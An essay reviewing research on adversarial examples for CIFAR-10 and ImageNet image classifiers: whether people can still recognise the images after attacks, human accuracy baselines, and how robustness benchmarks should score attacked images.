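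People should find it harder to draw alterations that fool a network on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 has fewer classes. To misclassify a frog, for example, a CIFAR-10 network has to label it as something like a ship or a deer, while an ImageNet network could label it as a chameleon. Cats and dogs are probably the easiest CIFAR-10 pair to confuse.

### A fair experiment on CIFAR-10

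Researchers could begin with 200 test images, 20 from each class, that both a standard WideResNet-28-10 and an adversarially trained one label correctly. Participants would paint up to 40 black pixels per image, about 4% of the picture, on an enlarged copy. The researchers would assign participants to groups at random, and every group would work on the same images.

| Group | What the participants see | Attempts per image |
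|---|---|---|
| Copying | The image and a computed mark | 10 |
| Inventing with feedback | The image, and the network's ten scores after each attempt | 10 |
| Inventing without feedback | The image only | 10 |
| Computer control | Nothing; a program draws random strokes of similar length | 10 |

Every group must have the same number of attempts. If a random scribble fools a network 5% of the time, ten different scribbles have about a 40% chance of including one that works, so a group allowed more attempts would seem skilled even if it learned nothing from the network's scores. With ten attempts for everyone, comparing the groups that invent marks with and without feedback would measure the value of feedback. Comparing the group without feedback to random strokes would measure what people already know about a network's weaknesses. They may know something, since *Humans can decipher adversarial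 images* (2018) reports that people can often tell which wrong label a network will choose. The researchers should also publish the success rate on the first attempt, and have the copying group redraw computed marks that failed as well as ones that worked.

A second set of people, who had not seen the originals, would then label the altered images, choosing from the ten classes. Others would label the unaltered versions, because some CIFAR-10 photographs are already hard to recognise. Bartoldson and colleagues found that people often fail on images altered by computed noise, and thick black lines could easily make images even harder to recognise. A drawing would count as a success only if the network misclassified it and most of the labellers still chose the original class. If the network misclassified 80 of the 200 drawings, but most labellers chose the original class for only 50 of those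 80, the success rate would be 25%, not 40%.

Participants should know this rule in advance and earn a reward only for drawings that pass both tests, as iNNk players do, because otherwise the simplest strategy is to paint over the animal.

If participants drew on paper, an unmarked print of each image would have to go through the same scanner. With 200 images, a success rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or more if some participants were much better than others. Each group would therefore need at least twenty people drawing on ten images each.

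## Whether people can still recognise the altered images

Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people to label the CIFAR-10 images on which AutoAttack had defeated their network, the leading robust one. The attack had changed each colour value by at most 8 levels, but on average the people mislabelled more than a third of the images. The researchers concluded that some of the images no longer showed the class on their label. RobustBench still counts the network's answers on such images as mistakes.

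### Three people and 2,629 attacked images

The network, a WideResNet-94-16, mislabels 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 at their own pace over several days. They viewed each attacked image on a web page, chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the unaltered version. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, labelled only the attacked versions and got 44.12% of them right.

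People's accuracy was an average of 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, and at least 21% lower for each person. The team called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers (three people and GPT-4) labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. There were 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones by this rule.

About 39% of the invalid images, or roughly 280, were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In the published examples, the attack had added features of birds, deer or dogs that the original photographs lacked. The other invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

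The attacked network's robustness probably contributed to this. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues in which altered images fooled people more easily if the attacked network had been trained for robustness. Attacks on a standard network may therefore produce far fewer invalid images, but nobody has repeated the CIFAR-10 study with one. The weaker attacks used in training may also produce invalid images. When the team altered a test picture of a horse with one such attack, ten steps of PGD, the result looked to people like either a horse or a dog.

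### What the 90.46% estimate means

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would correctly label 90.46% of the whole attacked test set. They assume that people would get all 7,371 of the other images right and add the average person's correct answers on the 2,629. They then repeat the calculation without the 727 invalid images:

| | All 10,000 images | The 9,273 left after removing invalid ones |
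|---|---|---|
| Correct answers by the network | 7,371 | 7,371 |
| Further correct answers by the average person | about 1,675 | about 1,574 |
| Network's accuracy | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Accuracy with the human answers added | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The estimate assumes that people would classify all 7,371 images correctly, but nobody tested them on those images, and people make mistakes even on unaltered ones. If they got 95% of the 7,371 right, the estimate would fall to 86.8%. The published figure is very close to the ceiling that the team's scaling laws predict, but the match is weak support for either number because the assumption can change the estimate by several points.

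The 90.46% is also not directly comparable with the network's 73.71%, because AutoAttack searched for images that this network, rather than people, would get wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. Their figure estimates how often the original class is still visible after an attack on the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

I would put less weight on the 96.46%, because images were removed based on the participants' own answers, which was bound to raise the human score. The average person had labelled only about 101 of the 727 removed images correctly (14%), little better than guessing. A fairer test would use one group of people to find the invalid images and another to measure accuracy on the rest.

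The 79.49% is hard to compare with other networks' scores because AutoAttack makes new images for each network it attacks. A picture that became unrecognisable in this test might stay clear in another, so each network would need its own human study. The team also looked for invalid images only among the network's failures. If people can't recognise some of the 7,371 images it classified correctly, the score still counts those as successes.

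Three insiders are a small and unusual sample. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which probably helped them, but they also knew the images had been attacked, which may have made them doubt their first impressions. The team has since put some of the images in an online quiz for other people to try.

### How well people label unaltered images

*CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) measured human accuracy on the complete, unaltered test set. Sixty students each labelled 1,000 images with no time limit, so six people saw each image. They averaged 93.91%, while the best network in the study, a wide residual network, reached 96.96%.

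All six students were right on 7,929 images, and all six were wrong on 29. At least four of the six were right on 9,574, so a vote would do better than a typical individual. The hardest images for people showed animals that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs or deer and horses, and most were not blurred or noisy. The best network was more accurate than people on the difficult images but scored only 98.64% on the 7,929 that every student got right.

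People also seem to cope better than networks with random noise. Ho-Phuoc added noise with a standard deviation of about 13 levels and asked one new participant to label 1,000 of the noisy images. This person scored 90.10%, while the best network scored 60.90% on the full noisy test set. One person's score is enough to show that most of the images were still recognisable, but not to estimate the human average precisely.

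The baseline depends on who labels the images. The CIFAR-N dataset contains crowd workers' labels for the CIFAR-10 training images. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports that single answers from these workers match the official labels only 81.9% to 82.8% of the time. Differences in care, rather than eyesight, probably explain some of the gap between these workers and the students.

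CIFAR-10H gives a more detailed baseline because it records how people's answers were distributed for each test image. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,571 people online, and each labelled 200 images, 20 from each class. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials to check that they were paying attention. After removing the 14 people who did badly on these checks, the researchers had 511,400 answers, about 51 per image.

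In an invented example, 31 of 51 people call an unaltered picture a cat and the other 20 call it a dog. If 30 of the 51 still say "cat" after an attack, the attack has hardly changed what people see, even though 21 of them disagree with the label. A tester who asked only one or three people could easily mistake this disagreement for an effect of the attack.

The images in the AutoAttack study were probably harder than average to recognise even before the attack. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H to show that people tend to disagree more about the images that networks get wrong. The three team members seem to have scored only about 85% to 89% on the unaltered versions of the 2,629 images, depending on whether their 25% drop is relative or in percentage points. Some of the 727 invalid images may therefore have been unclear before the attack.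 The team collected labels for both versions, so it could have counted those images separately.

### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Computed noise can also affect people who see an image only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people ImageNet photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. Participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

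The noise came from an attack on ten networks at once, some of which first blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The noise changed colour values by up to 32 levels, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. For comparison, the researchers added the same noise flipped upside down, so that it was equally strong but no longer lined up with the picture.

Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate with the noise than without it, and 22 were less accurate when the noise was the right way up than when it was upside down. The pattern of the noise therefore mattered, not just the loss of image quality. In another test, neither option was correct. People might see an airplane with noise designed to suggest a dog and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the class the noise was meant to suggest more often than chance would predict.

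Human accuracy fell by less than 10 points, whereas in 57% to 89% of cases the same images fooled networks that the attack had not used. Elsayed and colleagues do not claim any effect on people with unlimited time, and chose the size of the noise so that such people would still see the original class. The deceptive CIFAR-10 images are stronger evidence on that point, because the three labellers could look for as long as they liked.

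### Can people guess the network's wrong answer?

People who see that a picture shows a cat may still be able to tell why a network would call it a dog. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone tested this ability in eight experiments with about 1,800 people. They used five sets of images, none from CIFAR-10: computed patterns that networks classify as objects, handwritten digits with some altered pixels, images resembling television static, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces.

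In most of the experiments people had to guess which label a machine had given. Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance, which was between 81% and 98%. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated how often the average person matched it:

| Images | Options | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
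|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, random alternative | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, network's second choice as the alternative | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, guess the machine's label | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
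| Rendered objects | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are 48 options. Guessing gives an average of one match in 48 images, so anyone with two or more matches counts as above chance, as do half of the people with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing blindfolded would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-option experiments matched the network on even half of the images.

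They also ran new experiments to find out what the remaining agreement depends on. One pattern contained a bright orange curve, and a network had labelled it "volcano". People can pick "volcano" fairly easily when the alternatives are random labels, but much less easily when they are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all include something similar. For ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones, when guessing would give 25%. With newly made static images, people did no better than chance.

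The reanalysis is more convincing on how much people and networks agree, because a small advantage over guessing is easy to mistake for real understanding when the alternative answers are poor. But it does not show that the advantage is zero. People beat chance on all five original image sets, and some patterns, such as one of a chain-link fence, look like the object.

Neither paper settles this question for CIFAR-10 noise. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could interpret tiny changes spread over every pixel, and suggest that limited eyesight may be the reason. That explanation seems likely for attacks on a standard network. The roughly 280 deceptive images are an exception, because people gave the network's wrong answer for them without being asked to guess it.

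### Shapes that appear when the noise is averaged

Noise that looks meaningless can still contain a recognisable shape. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used many networks to generate adversarial changes to the same photograph, then averaged the changes. They reasoned that the random-looking noise specific to each network would cancel out, leaving anything the networks had in common.

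For ImageNet, the researchers averaged 2,700 sets of changes for each photograph, using 270 networks and ten slightly noisy copies of the photograph. They then showed people only the averaged change, rescaled to make it visible, and asked which of 20 classes the original photograph belonged to. People were right 80.7% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from guessing.

On CIFAR-10 they used 66 networks and up to 100 noisy copies per image. The averages showed the outlines of a car and a bird, and the face of a dog. No people took part in this test, so four other networks tried to name the original class from the changes alone:

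| Attack | Changes from one network | Averaged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD | 9% | 63% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 10% | 46% |
| DeepFool, which looks for a small change that crosses the boundary between classes | 10% | 21% |

The shapes are usually a kind of negative of the subject. Adding a faint negative of a bird to a picture of a bird lowers the contrast of the features that identify it. Attacks that aim for a particular wrong class can also add features of that class, but Menn and colleagues found these added features harder to see.

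The attack does seem to depend on the shapes. Four test networks had an average accuracy of 81.8% on unaltered ImageNet photographs. Averaged changes lowered this to between 32% and 37% when restricted to the object, but only to between 61% and 69% when restricted to the background, even though the background covers a larger area.

This supports the view that part of the noise acts on features people also use, but it does not show that people could see those features in an ordinary attacked image. On CIFAR-10, even the test networks did no better than chance on the changes from a single network, and bringing out the shape took thousands of attacks on one picture.

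### When the network's answer is an error

Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered image, assuming that a small change cannot alter the true class. The standard CIFAR-10 tests do the same. The human study suggests that this assumption fails for about 7% of the test set (727 images) when AutoAttack targets the leading network. Fort has also objected to the assumption, but on the basis of two pictures, which is much weaker evidence.

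A better rule would be to count an answer as an error if people who see only the altered image still choose the original class about as often as other people do for the unaltered one. Suppose 48 of 51 people call an unaltered photograph a cat, and the network calls the altered version a dog:

| Answers from 51 people who see only the altered image | How to score the network's "dog" |
|---|---|
| 46 cat, 5 dog | Error |
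| 6 cat, 45 dog | Not an error |
| 20 cat, 16 dog, 15 other classes | Leave the image out |

The labellers should have as much time as they want, because a mistake made after 63 milliseconds says little about what the picture shows.

Even when the network keeps its original answer, researchers should check whether people can still recognise the image. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large, visible changes to images while keeping the network's answer the same. On CIFAR-10 the network gave the original label every time, but a separate recognition program was right only about 49% of the time, and the images were also hard to recognise in a pilot test with five people. An ordinary accuracy test would count all the network's answers as correct, although people can no longer recognise many of the images.

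For most results on computed noise, a better rule for which images to remove would change little. A standard network with 0% robust accuracy stays at 0% whichever images the tester removes. Even for the leading network, Bartoldson and colleagues consider 1,902 of the 2,629 failed images valid, which leaves 727 in dispute. The rule matters more for comparisons near the top of the leaderboard, where the leading network, at 73.71%, is ahead of a rival at 71.07% by only 264 images, far fewer than the number in dispute.

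People can almost certainly still recognise the original class in images rotated by up to 30 degrees, so the network's scores on those images are valid. For CIFAR-10 images altered with scratches, strong recolouring or thick hand-drawn lines, nobody seems to have collected the human labels needed to tell how often the network is mistaken when its answer differs from the original label.
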